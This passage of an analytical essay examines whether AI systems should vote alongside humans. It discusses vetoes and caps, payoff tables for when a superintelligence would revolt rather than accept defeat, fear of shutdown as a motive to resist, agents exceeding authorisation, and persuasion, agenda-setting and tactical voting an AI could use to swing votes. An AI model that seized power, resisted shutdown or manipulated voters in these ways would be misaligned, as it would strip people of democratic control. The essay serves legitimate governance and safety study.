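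The simplest way to avoid the problem of super-beneficiaries is not to create them. Shulman and Bostrom discuss Nicholas Agar's argument that humans have a moral reason to oppose beings whose claims would override their own. Choosing not to create such beings does not help if somebody else does. It would also be a loss in the eyes of anyone who thinks that a future full of very happy minds would be good.

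A better reply is that capacity for pleasure is the wrong basis for political power. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, see serious problems with Brighouse and Fleurbaey's weighting and defend a rival criterion based on personal autonomy. If votes exist to protect people's control over their own lives, an AI with a thousand times a human's pleasure does not obviously have a thousand times as much autonomy to protect. An AI with plans spanning thousands of years might still claim more autonomy than a human, so this reply only weakens the case for extra votes.

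Stakes are also hard to measure. Brighouse and Fleurbaey admit that measuring them requires a theory of justice that compares people's situations. It is already difficult to compare a pensioner's interests with a student's, and nobody has a method for comparing either with the interests of a machine whose experiences are in doubt. The machine would also gain votes by overstating its interests. Until such a method exists, an AI's stakes can justify at most an equal vote.

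Shulman and Bostrom favor a compromise. They compare three options: giving all resources to humans, giving all to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. Digital minds would make the world so rich that humans might find the split at least 90% as good as having everything, while the super-beneficiaries would lose almost nothing.

This works for wealth, because a small share of a vast fortune is still large, but it does not work for votes. If the digital minds voted together, humans with 0.01% of the votes could not defeat any proposal, including one to take away their 0.01% of the resources. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that the hard part is keeping such a bargain in force, and suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold it. Human security would then depend on those minds having been built correctly and never changing.

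In *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, John proposes that AGIs should serve a process that responds to every person's values, so that outcomes depend on both how many people care about something and how much. A minority's unusual values would still shape some of the future even if 51% of people disagreed with them. John gives the AI no vote of its own, so it can't outvote humans. But if digital minds counted among the people whose values matter, the strength of their preferences could dominate the process, just as it would dominate a stake-weighted vote.

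### Vetoes, separate majorities and protected rights

If humans cannot rely on their share of the votes, they need a rule that works whatever the AI's weight. Four kinds of rule could prevent outright dominance. Under a human veto, a measure that wins the joint count would still fail if most humans voted against it, and an AI veto would give the AI the same power. A rule of separate majorities would count human and AI votes separately and require both groups to approve. Protected rights would prevent any ordinary vote from deciding certain subjects.

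The table shows what happens when 60% of humans take one side and a single AI takes the other. In the first two cases the AI has one vote, and in the last two it has more than half of all votes.

| Case | No safeguard | Human veto | AI veto | Separate majorities | Protected rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI vote, humans for, AI against | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes unless it breaches a right |
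| One AI vote, humans against, AI for | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| AI majority, humans for, AI against | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| AI majority, humans against, AI for | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes unless it breaches a right |

A human veto stops the AI from imposing a measure, but an AI with a majority of the weight can still block whatever the humans want, as the third case shows. If each human voted by coin toss, the veto would cut that AI's voting power only from 100% to 50%, because the AI would still decide every question that a human majority supported. Preventing the AI from blocking measures this way requires a limit on its weight. If its weight were capped at 1% of the total, it could block a measure only if fewer than about 50.5% of humans supported it.

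An AI veto does the reverse, giving much more power to an AI that would otherwise have almost none. In the coin-toss model, the power of an AI with one vote would rise from 0.08% to 50%, the same as an AI with a majority has under a human veto. Some people might still want an AI veto as a safety device, for example so that a superintelligence could stop a measure that would accidentally cause a disaster. Letting the AI delay the measure and make the humans vote again would achieve much of the same without letting it block the measure forever.

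If a measure needs separate majorities of humans and AIs, an AI can't outvote humans by copying itself, since even a billion copies would change only the AI count. But this rule also makes it hard to pass anything, because whichever side prefers the status quo can block a change. The measure fails in all four cases.

Like all vetoes, the safeguards in the table can only block measures that would otherwise pass. When a measure fails, existing law stays in force without needing anyone's approval. A veto therefore favours people who prefer existing law, even when that law is unjust or badly out of date. It also gives its holder bargaining power. An AI that could block every budget might do so until humans agreed to build it more data centres.

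Protected rights are more selective, because they leave ordinary questions to the vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think such rights follow from the same principle as proportional votes. Where only one person has a stake, as with her thoughts or her physical safety, she alone should decide, however large the majority against her. On this view, the AI's weight in a referendum gives it no more power over a human's body than her neighbours have. However, these rights do little for humans who keep losing votes on taxes, energy or land. A right to enough food and energy to live on would have to be on the list of protected rights before humans lost their share of the votes.

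Someone also has to interpret and enforce the rights. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that purpose-built AIs, or "treaty bots", could enforce a constitution almost permanently, because exact copies with the same commitments could replace them. They add that the same technology could also preserve tyranny. In a joint voting system, it would also preserve early drafting mistakes.

The wording of a question can reverse the effect of a veto, which matters most when the question is about the AI's own right to vote. An AI with a veto can block any proposal to withdraw its vote, and so keep it forever. If its vote instead expires every five years unless a majority of humans renews it, the AI has no proposal to block, and humans can end its vote by not renewing it.

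## Whose interests the AI's vote would serve, and whether it would accept defeat

A human veto or a cap on the AI's votes protects people only if the AI obeys the result when it loses. Whether it would obey depends on what it is voting for and what it could gain by refusing.

### Owners, citizens and the AI itself

An AI's vote could follow its owner's instructions, the wishes of citizens, or aims of its own.

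If the AI obeys its owner, the owner gains its votes. One extra vote among a million hardly matters. But if designers gave the AI 100,000 votes because of its accuracy, its owner could decide every fairly close question. The AI would use its accuracy to work out which option suited the owner, so that accuracy would not help the public.

*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) suggests that the law might exclude obedient AIs from voting, since their votes would duplicate those of the people they serve. This would be hard to enforce, because a company could secretly train an AI to favour the company's interests while presenting it as independent. It may also be unclear who owns the AI when one company trains it, another writes its instructions and a government licenses it. An obedient AI accepts defeat if its owner does, so the danger is a human who refuses to accept defeat and has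 a superintelligence to help.

If the AI votes for whatever most citizens want, its vote can change the result only when the human vote goes against their wishes. Suppose 400,000 of a million citizens vote on a new stadium, and 208,000 of them support it. If 60% of the citizens who didn't vote are against it, about 55% of all citizens oppose the stadium, even though it won the human vote. An AI with more than 16,000 votes could reverse the result.

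However, the AI's estimate might be the only evidence of what the absent citizens think. If a survey could confirm it, the government could hold the vote again without the AI's ballot. People can also vote against their own wishes when they are wrong about the facts, for example when someone who wants lower rents votes for a law that would raise them. The AI would then have to choose between what voters asked for and what they hoped to get.

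Such an AI has no interests of its own, but it might still refuse to accept a result. If it believed the vote count misrepresented the public, it could overturn the result on the public's behalf. It would be safe only if it also gave enough weight to citizens' wish for results to stand.

An AI with its own aims is a separate party that can lose a vote, like the AGIs in Kontio and Salmi's proposal. Even with little voting power, it gets the result it wants half the time if it agrees with the human majority half the time. Goldstein and Salib suggest the law could require new AIs to vary randomly in ideology or to have basic liberal values. Random variation would make it harder for anyone to create a bloc of loyal voters, but only the liberal values would give an AI a reason to accept defeat.

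Designers may not know what aims their AI has. An AI that seems to obey its owner could have aims that its training produced by accident, and designers could not detect those aims from its votes until the aims conflicted with the owner's instructions.

### An AI that represents future people or animals

The three cases cover every way of deciding the AI's vote, as long as "aims of its own" includes unselfish ones, but they don't identify everyone who might benefit. For example, an AI could vote on behalf of future people or animals, who can't instruct it or tell it that it has misunderstood them. If a government tells the AI how to vote for them, the AI is obeying an owner. If the AI uses its own judgment, it has unselfish aims of its own.

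Unselfish aims could make an AI less willing to accept defeat. An AI that wants more electricity for itself can try again after losing a vote, but if an AI represents animals and a species dies out because of a vote, winning a later one would not bring the species back. If the AI also counts the interests of billions of future people, it may consider almost any resistance justified. A human representative could reason in the same way, but would usually lack the means to overturn the result.

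### Why human losers usually comply

Parties that lose elections usually give up power even though no higher authority can force them to. Political scientists call a democracy self-enforcing when the people in power want to hold elections and everyone is willing to comply with the results.

In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, Przeworski explains how self-interest could be enough to make losers accept defeat. He imagines a country that chooses its government by tossing a coin. The losers could gain in the short run by rebelling, but they do better by waiting if they have a good enough chance of winning later tosses. The winners keep holding tosses because they would otherwise face violent resistance. In *Why do Political Parties Obey the Election Results?*, he argues that cultural explanations of compliance are highly unlikely. According to Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept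 their losses*, he considers democracy consolidated when "all the losers want to do is to try again" under the same conditions.

Voting also shows each side how a fight might end. If all citizens are equally strong and equally armed, the side with more votes would probably win a war, so the losers have a reason to give in. Przeworski recognises that this reason weakens once war becomes professional and technical, because the number of votes is then a poor guide to strength. A superintelligence with one vote would be an extreme case, since it would count as the weakest possible party whatever its actual strength.

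His historical evidence also suggests that dominance is dangerous. Democracies were more likely to fall when one party held over two-thirds of the seats in the legislature. Income mattered much more, though, and no democracy had fallen in a country with an income per person above $6,055 in 1985 dollars. Wealth probably helps partly because people with comfortable lives have a lot to lose in a civil war. An AI that expected to win without much damage would not have that reason for restraint, even if AI had made everyone rich.

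*Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon, 2006) objects that Przeworski's account doesn't explain why countries hold elections, since tossing a coin would work just as well. In Fearon's model, a ruler decides how much of a country's wealth to share, and citizens can remove the ruler only if enough of them rebel together. If each citizen sees only their own share, nobody knows whether others are angry enough to join a revolt, and the ruler can keep everything. Elections solve this because everyone knows when one is due and can see if the ruler cancels it or ignores the result, so the public can then rebel together.

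This depends on the public being able to win a revolt. In the simplest version of the model, a ruler who values each period at 0.9 of the one before will share up to 90% of the wealth to avoid a revolt that is certain to succeed. By the same calculation, a superintelligent ruler facing a single revolt with a 5% chance of success would share at most 4.5%.

Fearon also identifies gradual fraud as a weakness. A ruler can buy up media outlets or pack an electoral commission in steps too small to trigger a revolt. An AI could do the same, and might judge how far it could go better than any human ruler.

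### When revolt pays

Suppose winning a vote is worth 1 per period and, as in the earlier example, each later period counts for 0.9 of the one before. A loser who complies gets nothing now but has an even chance of winning each later vote. Those chances are worth 0.45 in the next period, 0.405 in the one after, and so on, for a total of 4.5.

A successful revolt brings permanent control, worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10 in total. The table compares three losers, assuming a failed revolt leaves them with nothing.

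| Loser | Chance of success | Cost of revolt | Value of revolt | Value of complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human faction | 20% | 1 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Weaker AI | 40% | 0 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Superintelligence | 95% | 0 | 9.5 | 4.5 |

The human faction and the weaker AI comply out of self-interest. The superintelligence would gain more by revolting even if it were certain to win every later vote, because complying would then be worth only 9 to it. Any AI that suffers no losses from the fight itself would comply, given an even chance of winning later votes, only if a revolt had less than a 45% chance of success.

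Revolt becomes less attractive if it destroys part of what the winner would control. In Fearon's formal version of Przeworski's model, each side accepts elections if its chance of winning them is at least its chance of winning by force multiplied by the share of wealth that would survive the fighting. If fighting destroyed a fifth of the wealth, an AI with a 95% chance of winning by force would need a 76% chance of winning elections. Designers could give it enough votes for that, but humans would then lose about three-quarters of the decisions on which they opposed it. The AI would accept an even chance only if fighting destroyed at least 47% of the wealth.

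Whether a loser accepts defeat also depends on what happens to it afterwards. LSE's *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states* (2014) points out that rulers who have never seen a peaceful handover can't know whether they would survive one as political contenders or face prison, exile or death. An AI might fear deletion. If each defeat carried a 10% chance that humans would switch it off for good, the value of complying would fall from 4.5 to about 2.8, and the weaker AI in the table would revolt. A promise not to switch off an AI for losing a vote could therefore make it more likely to comply. But humans would still need to be able to switch it off for other reasons, and the AI might not trust them to do so only for those reasons.

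The numbers are invented, but the problem doesn't depend on their exact values. If an AI is almost certain to succeed in taking control, with little loss to itself, the hope of winning later gives it little reason to accept defeat. It would then accept defeat only because of its values or limits on its power.

### Whether anyone could limit its power

Dickens (2026), in *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, doubts that such limits would last. Dickens argues that liberal democracy depends on a balance of power in which no individual can do too much damage, and that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would end this balance even if somebody solved the alignment problem. Suppose DARPA, the US military's research agency, built the first ASI and the head of the project decided to seize power. If the president sent troops to capture the data centres, the AI could defeat them. If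 Congress ordered DARPA to hand over the AI, DARPA could refuse. Democracy would survive only as long as whoever controlled the AI allowed it, and some theorists call this kind of dependence domination even if nobody abuses it.

Dickens describes two ways this might not happen. The first is slow progress, with many people controlling AI at every stage and no new generation strong enough to defeat all copies of the previous one. In the example above, this would keep an AI's chance of a successful revolt low enough for it to comply. But advanced AI needs expensive computers, developers have strong reasons not to share it, and wide access would make misuse easier. The second is that the AI itself protects democracy and refuses orders to violate people's liberties.

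A reply posted below the essay argues that "strong default" overstates the case. Dozens of rival organisations are developing AI, so none may get far enough ahead to dominate. The United States had overwhelming military superiority in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but could not use it to establish stable governments. Nuclear weapons did not lead to worldwide totalitarianism either. People inside an organisation might also sabotage or expose its attempt to seize power, and the organisation's data centres would still need energy and workers from the surrounding country.

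The argument about rivals is the strongest, because it would apply no matter how capable the AIs became, as long as they stayed roughly equal. The other arguments depend on the AI still needing people. An occupying army needs local officials, and a dictator needs soldiers who follow orders, but a superintelligence with enough robots might need neither. So the reply is more convincing for the first years after someone builds a superintelligence than for the decades that follow.

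Goldstein and Salib are more optimistic about liberal institutions. They point out that no entity in history has had uncontested military and economic dominance, and that elections, individual rights and the separation of powers help prevent it. They argue that if one private company owned all the AI labour, voters could easily take over the company and share its wealth. But this assumes that the company would obey, which Dickens doubts. They also argue that AIs enforcing a dictator's rule might have goals of their own and come into conflict with the dictator. That would make the dictator less secure but would not necessarily return power to voters.

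If Dickens is right, humans might win every joint vote and still get only what the AI, or its owner, allowed.

### An AI that refuses its operator

If nobody can limit a superintelligence's power, it will accept losing a vote only if its values lead it to. Fearon observes that liberal theorists since John Locke have avoided relying on leaders' virtue, because power is too tempting. Engineers may have more control over an AI's values than voters have over a politician's, but they would still have to choose the right values and check that the AI had them.

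In *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies* (2023), Friederich argues against making AGI intent-aligned, meaning that it always tries to do what its operators want. Such an AGI would give its operators enormous power, and he thinks someone would almost certainly abuse that power eventually, even if the first operators were kind. Laws restricting access to the AGI would offer limited protection, because if a political leader broke them, the AGI would not resist and other people might be too weak to.

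Friederich instead suggests developing AGI as a social project that lasts for generations. The AGI would respect human and civil rights, support human welfare and resist takeover by any individual. He calls this arrangement symbiotic because humans would also accommodate some of the AGI's preferences. He compares it to academia, whose norms help researchers resist pressure from powerful people, and to a constitutional court. Either public or private ownership might work.

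He also considers whether to build an obedient AGI first and change it later. This might reduce the risk of an AGI that nobody can control, but the people who controlled an obedient one might never agree to give it up.

In a joint vote, a symbiotic AI would have its own aims, so its owner would not control how it voted. It might accept defeat because it valued democratic rules. But the independence that lets it resist a dictator could also let it resist voters. If 55% of humans voted to reduce the AI's powers, it would have to judge whether the vote was a legitimate decision or the start of a takeover, with its own powers at stake. Friederich accepts that an AGI designed to resist takeover could also develop unplanned preferences, such as one about whether people should live in big cities. Such a preference would be harmless if the AI accepted being outvoted on it, but could otherwise be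 disastrous.

Dickens sees a similar difficulty with an AI that always protects democracy. It would have to resist attempts to change that commitment, so its designers could not correct a mistake in how they had defined it. It might also prevent people from replacing democracy with something better. A partial solution would be for the AI to accept changes passed by a fixed procedure, such as two human votes five years apart. It would still have to judge whether the votes were free and fair, but it would have less room to reject a result just because it disagreed.

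### What the incidents of 2026 show

The incidents of 2026 in which AI agents exceeded their authorisation show that an AI told to stay within limits may not do so. An agent may break a rule simply because the rule prevents it from finishing its task, even if it has no plan to gain power over anyone. An AI voter could disregard a lost vote for the same reason.

The incidents do not show that an AI would reject a democratic decision. The agents had no part in making the rules they broke, so the incidents don't test Kontio and Salmi's claim that taking part gives members a reason to accept the outcome. The incidents also don't show how often agents comply, because an agent that stays within its limits is rarely reported. And the incidents involved systems that people could still shut down.

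A more direct experiment would be to let an AI agent argue for a plan, outvote the agent, and leave it a way to carry out the plan anyway. Researchers could vary how much the agent lost by complying and whether it believed anyone was watching. Compliance would be encouraging, but it would be weak evidence about a superintelligence, which might recognise the test and behave well until it had a real chance to win.

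## How the AI could manipulate the vote

An AI that accepted every defeat could still change results by acting before the vote. Suppose the AI in the standard example persuades 2% of the million human voters to switch sides. Each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so 20,000 switches move the margin by 40,000 votes, compared with one vote for the AI's own ballot.

If the AI can switch 20,000 voters, it has as much influence as if it held 40,000 votes. That is enough to decide about 40% of questions if human support is equally likely to be anywhere from 45% to 55%. Limiting the AI's votes therefore doesn't reduce most of its influence. Besides persuading people, the AI could control which options they vote on, cast its own votes tactically, or affect who turns out.

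### Experiments on AI persuasion

AI is already more persuasive than expert humans in written conversation, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

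The AI models raised agreement by about 13 points compared with the control group. Random members of the public raised it by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, the best performers in a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters by 8.3. The debaters included four world champions, who had chosen the issues with their colleagues and averaged about eight hours of paid research. Most of the debaters later trained against the AI that had beaten them, but it still raised agreement by 4.1 points more than they did.

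The AI's main advantage seems to be volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while trained debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the same length and speed, it did no better than the debaters. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants could barely tell when a partner's claims were false.

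In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading would offer little protection in a referendum, because an AI could talk to voters in the final week before the vote.

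A larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested what makes an AI persuasive by having 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 UK adults. Of eight strategies, telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, and was 27% more effective than simply telling it to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

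The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Almost 30% of the AI's claims under those conditions were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. In a follow-up with one model, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

Effects on support for candidates were smaller in the United States. In 2024 Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump for president. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by around 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect lasted a month, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* puts the shift among likely Trump voters at 3.9 points towards Harris,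 roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020.

In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved people about 10 points towards a candidate they had opposed. Effects also reached double digits in the experiment closest to a joint vote on a yes-or-no question, in which a chatbot argued about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. The effect may have been larger than in conversations about Trump because people had weaker opinions about psychedelics.

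People who come to like a candidate slightly more may still not vote for them. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* notes that the American chatbots seldom changed how people planned to vote. According to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, senior author David Rand said that about one in 25 American participants reported changing how they planned to vote, compared with one in ten in Canada and Poland. At the American rate, the AI in the standard example would have to talk to half the electorate to switch 20,000 votes.

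### Effects in real elections

People in these experiments had agreed to take part, whereas a real campaign has to get voters' attention first. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) reported two experiments with more than 10,000 people, in which chatbots were about as persuasive as videos and campaign advertisements. After adding the cost of reaching people, they estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning.

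At those prices, switching 20,000 voters would cost about $1 million to $1.5 million, which a large AI company could easily afford. But Chen and colleagues also found traditional campaigns much easier to expand, because it is hard to get many people to talk to a political chatbot.

A judicial election in Wisconsin in April 2026 showed how hard it is to get voters to talk to an AI. A group supporting one candidate sent messages from an AI assistant to more than 1.1 million voters, and just over 10,000 replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). At that response rate, an AI that texted everyone in the standard example would have about 9,000 conversations. If one person in 25 then switched, the margin would move by about 700 votes, which is far more than the AI could move it with its own ballot but far less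 than 40,000.

AI also appeared to have little effect on the US midterm elections of November 2026. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that campaigns and their supporters spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, over 90% of it supporting Republicans, many of whom lost. Many of the advertisements were absurd, including one that showed Democrats hiding inside a Trojan horse. Foreign influence campaigns struggled to reach real voters, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. These are analysts' judgments, since nobody knows how the same elections would have gone without AI. They are also weak evidence about conversations with AI, which Hackenburg and colleagues found much more persuasive than a written message.

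A superintelligence might not have trouble getting attention, because people would come to it for advice. Surveys suggest that 8% to 40% of American adults have already used AI for election information, depending on the question asked. NPR's *Voters are increasingly using AI chatbots to fact-check and compare candidates* (2026) describes a West Virginia voter who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. If most citizens did this before every referendum, the AI could have half a million conversations without starting any of them. The Wisconsin figures would then be a poor guide to its influence.

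### Controlling the options

An AI that decided the order of votes could sometimes get its way without changing anyone's mind. Suppose a city can afford a park, a library or a tram line, and its million voters form three groups:

- 340,000 prefer the park, then the library, then the tram.
- 330,000 prefer the library, then the tram, then the park.
- 330,000 prefer the tram, then the park, then the library.

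The park beats the library by 670,000 votes to 330,000, and the library beats the tram by the same margin. But the tram beats the park by 660,000 to 340,000. This is a voting cycle, so no option is the clear choice of the majority.

If the city votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the option that enters last wins. An AI that wants the tram can schedule the park against the library first, so that the park wins and then loses to the tram. An AI that wants the park can start with the library against the tram. Both schedules look fair, and the AI's own ballot doesn't change the outcome of either.

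In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that an agenda setter can have far more power than this. His theorem covers policies that differ in at least two ways, such as the level of tax and the size of the army. It assumes that each voter has an ideal policy and prefers policies closer to it. If every policy loses to at least one other under majority rule, the agenda setter can lead voters from any policy to any other through a series of proposals, each beating the one before. Every voter may like the final policy less than the starting one.

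Dividing money can have the same result. Suppose three equally large regions share a budget of $99 million, and voters care only about their own region. An AI that controls the agenda wants the money for data centres.

| Proposal | Region A | Region B | Region C | Data centres | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 33 | 33 | 33 | 0 | |
| 1 | 34 | 34 | 0 | 31 | A and B |
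| 2 | 35 | 0 | 1 | 63 | A and C |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 96 | B and C |

Each proposal wins two-thirds of the vote, yet after three votes the regions have $3 million between them.

This works only if voters judge each proposal by itself. Region A would reject the first proposal if it foresaw the third. McKelvey's theorem likewise assumes that people vote honestly on each pair of options without looking ahead. It also assumes that the agenda setter knows their preferences and can propose anything. The theorem doesn't apply when the options lie on a single scale, such as the level of one tax, and everyone prefers levels closer to their own ideal. In that case, the middle voter's ideal beats every alternative.

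Legislatures are usually more stable than McKelvey's theorem might suggest, partly because their rules restrict which proposals reach a vote. A total democracy might have fewer restrictions. In Banks's Culture, anyone can call a ballot, which is close to the freedom the theorem's agenda setter needs. A superintelligence that talked to voters every day could also estimate their preferences much better than any politician.

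### Tactical voting

The AI could also gain by voting for an option that isn't its favourite. Suppose 400,000 people vote for the park, 390,000 for the library and 210,000 for the tram, and the option with the most votes wins. An AI with 50,000 votes likes the tram best and the park least. The park wins if the AI votes honestly, but the AI can make the library win with 440,000 votes by voting for it instead.

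Changing the voting rule cannot remove this incentive entirely. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that every rule for choosing one winner from ranked ballots sometimes rewards a voter for ranking the options dishonestly, unless one voter is a dictator. The theorem assumes that at least three options can win, that voters may rank them in any order, and that the rule does not involve chance.

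With only two options, voters under majority rule always do best by voting honestly, because a vote for the option they like less can only help it win. The standard example is therefore safe from tactical voting as long as the question stands alone. But if designers try to extend this protection by turning every choice into a series of yes-or-no questions, whoever orders the questions can exploit cycles in the majority's preferences.

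Some researchers hoped that tactical voting might be too hard to calculate. In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick showed that under some voting rules, working out whether a tactical vote can succeed is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly.

NP-hardness offers little protection against a superintelligence, because it describes the worst cases and many ordinary ones are easy. For a single voter who knows the other ballots, the difficulty comes from the number of options. Five options can be ranked in 120 ways and ten in about 3.6 million, so a computer could test every ranking. With 30 options, even a superintelligence might be unable to guarantee finding the best ballot, but it would only need a method that usually worked.

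Tactical voting is harder in practice than in theory because voters rarely know how everyone else will vote. A superintelligence could predict their votes from its conversations with them. A complicated voting rule might then stop humans from voting tactically, but not the AI. The AI could also tell 20,000 followers exactly how to vote, which would make it a powerful tactical voter even with only one ballot of its own.

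### Manipulating what society appears to want

In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Seth Baum (2024), a researcher at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, asks how people could control an AI system designed to follow society's combined values by manipulating those values. This applies directly to an AI that votes for whatever most citizens want. An AI could also use the same methods to manipulate the human vote.

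Combining values requires decisions about standing (whose values count), measurement (how to identify those values) and aggregation (how to combine them). Designers could manipulate the result by giving standing only to their allies, asking loaded questions, or drawing electoral districts that favour one side. Once the system is running, others can change who takes part or what participants believe. Baum's examples range from advertising and voter intimidation to forced assimilation and genocide.

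In his most extreme case, one country spends its money on AI and another on weapons. The first builds a powerful AI that follows the values of everyone alive. The second then kills the first country's population, so the AI follows the killers' values. A rule that counts everyone equally could therefore give someone a reason to reduce the number of people it counts.

An AI could exclude voters much more quietly by giving them the wrong information. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports on researchers who tested seven chatbot services before the 2026 midterms. They found that 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The article gives no sign that these errors were deliberate, but an AI that made them only when talking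 to one side's supporters could change a result without persuading anyone. It would have to keep 40,000 people at home to have the same effect as persuading 20,000 to switch sides.

AI voters can also be manipulated. Baum warns that if many AIs are copies of one system, a single cyberattack could change the values of them all. In a joint vote, this would give an attacker control of every vote the copies held.

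A vote of society can't settle these design questions, because the result would depend on who voted and how the votes were counted. Designers therefore have to decide, and Baum notes that they could choose "an ethically defensible option for an ethically indefensible reason". For example, they could defend basing the AI's votes on equality, accuracy or stakes, but choose whichever gives their preferred side the most power.

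### When persuasion becomes manipulation

Baum defines manipulation broadly enough to include teaching ethics and campaigning for women's right to vote, so he needs a way to separate good manipulation from bad. He suggests asking whether society's existing decisions allow it, whether it improves how society counts people's values, and whether an independent ethical theory supports it. Moral philosophers often use the word more narrowly, for influence through deception, social pressure or emotional appeals, and contrast it with rational persuasion.

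The narrower meaning is more useful for judging what an AI says to voters, but some cases are still hard to classify. Suppose a superintelligence knows that a dam will collapse unless the city raises taxes to repair it. The AI could explain the engineering, mention only the facts that favour repair, or invent a story about a child who drowned. The invented story is manipulation even though the AI is right about the dam. Mentioning only the favourable facts is harder to classify. Rand says that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission", in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

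If the AI persuades voters that a dam is dangerous, one test of its method is whether the same method could have persuaded them that the dam was safe. If it could, their agreement doesn't show that they understood the danger. A good explanation should work better when it is true, because listeners can check it against what they know. Current AI persuasion does badly on this test, because its success seems to depend more on the number of claims than on their accuracy.

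The test becomes harder to apply as the gap in ability grows. If no voter can follow the engineering, everyone has to rely on what the AI tells them. That need not involve manipulation, as patients often trust doctors whose reasoning they can't check. But a doctor can't predict exactly how a patient will respond to every possible wording. A superintelligence might be able to, and might also foresee the effect of saying nothing, so choosing what to say could amount to choosing the result.

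Demanding that the AI have no influence would therefore make no sense. Voters could reasonably demand that it choose its words to help them understand, and that it give them the same facts whichever way they lean. This seems possible with current systems. In a Canadian study, a chatbot that explained party positions improved people's understanding but had little effect on their party preference or voting intention (Macdonald, 2026).

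The best argument for letting the AI manipulate people when it is right is that a lie might save thousands of lives when voters would ignore an honest explanation. But voters can't distinguish an AI that lies because it is right from one that is mistaken or seeking more power, so permitting the first would also protect the others. The argument also applies only to questions of fact, not to value judgments such as how much tax people should pay to reduce a small risk. In real emergencies, a power to delay the decision would help without deceiving anyone.

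### Safeguards

Five safeguards could limit the AI's influence, but each leaves a gap.

| Safeguard | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Secret campaigning by AI | Persuasion by an AI that voters know is an AI |
| Rival AIs | One-sided arguments | Errors and interests that the AIs share |
| Human control of the agenda | The AI's choice and ordering of options | Persuasion of the people in control |
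| Secret ballots | Bribes and threats | Predictions based on conversations |
| A ban on campaigning | Open appeals for votes | Slanted answers to questions |

Telling voters that they are talking to an AI is probably the weakest safeguard. Chen and colleagues had a chatbot tell some participants it was human and others it was an AI, and found no significant difference in how much it persuaded them. In the experiments on candidates, participants even knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Requiring an AI to publish everything it tells voters might do more, because journalists could then check whether it told different groups different things. But it would also expose voters' private conversations unless someone removed identifying details.

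Rival AIs could point out each other's omissions and warn voters where a series of proposals would lead. In the budget example, a rival would only have to show region A the third proposal. This requires a rival of similar ability, which the standard example lacks. Even two equally capable AIs might make the same mistakes, or both favour giving AIs more power. The persuasion experiments had only one persuader in each conversation, so they don't show whether people would reach the truth after hearing two AIs argue against each other. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that the companies that supply persuasive AI could tilt public debate by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

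If people set the agenda, the AI could not order the votes itself. But if the agenda were set by a committee of nine, the AI would have to persuade only five members, and the committee would gain the power the AI had lost. Fixed rules would leave less to control. For example, the city could draw the order of votes by lot and refuse to reopen a budget for a year. The budget sequence would then stop after the first proposal, although region C would still lose everything for that year. Neither human control of the agenda nor fixed rules would prevent tactical voting.

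Secret ballots make it hard for an AI to buy votes or punish opponents, since it can't check how anyone voted, but the AI could still infer a person's likely vote from years of conversation with them. Keeping the running totals secret until the AI has voted would make tactical voting only slightly harder, because the AI could still use its predictions of how people will vote.

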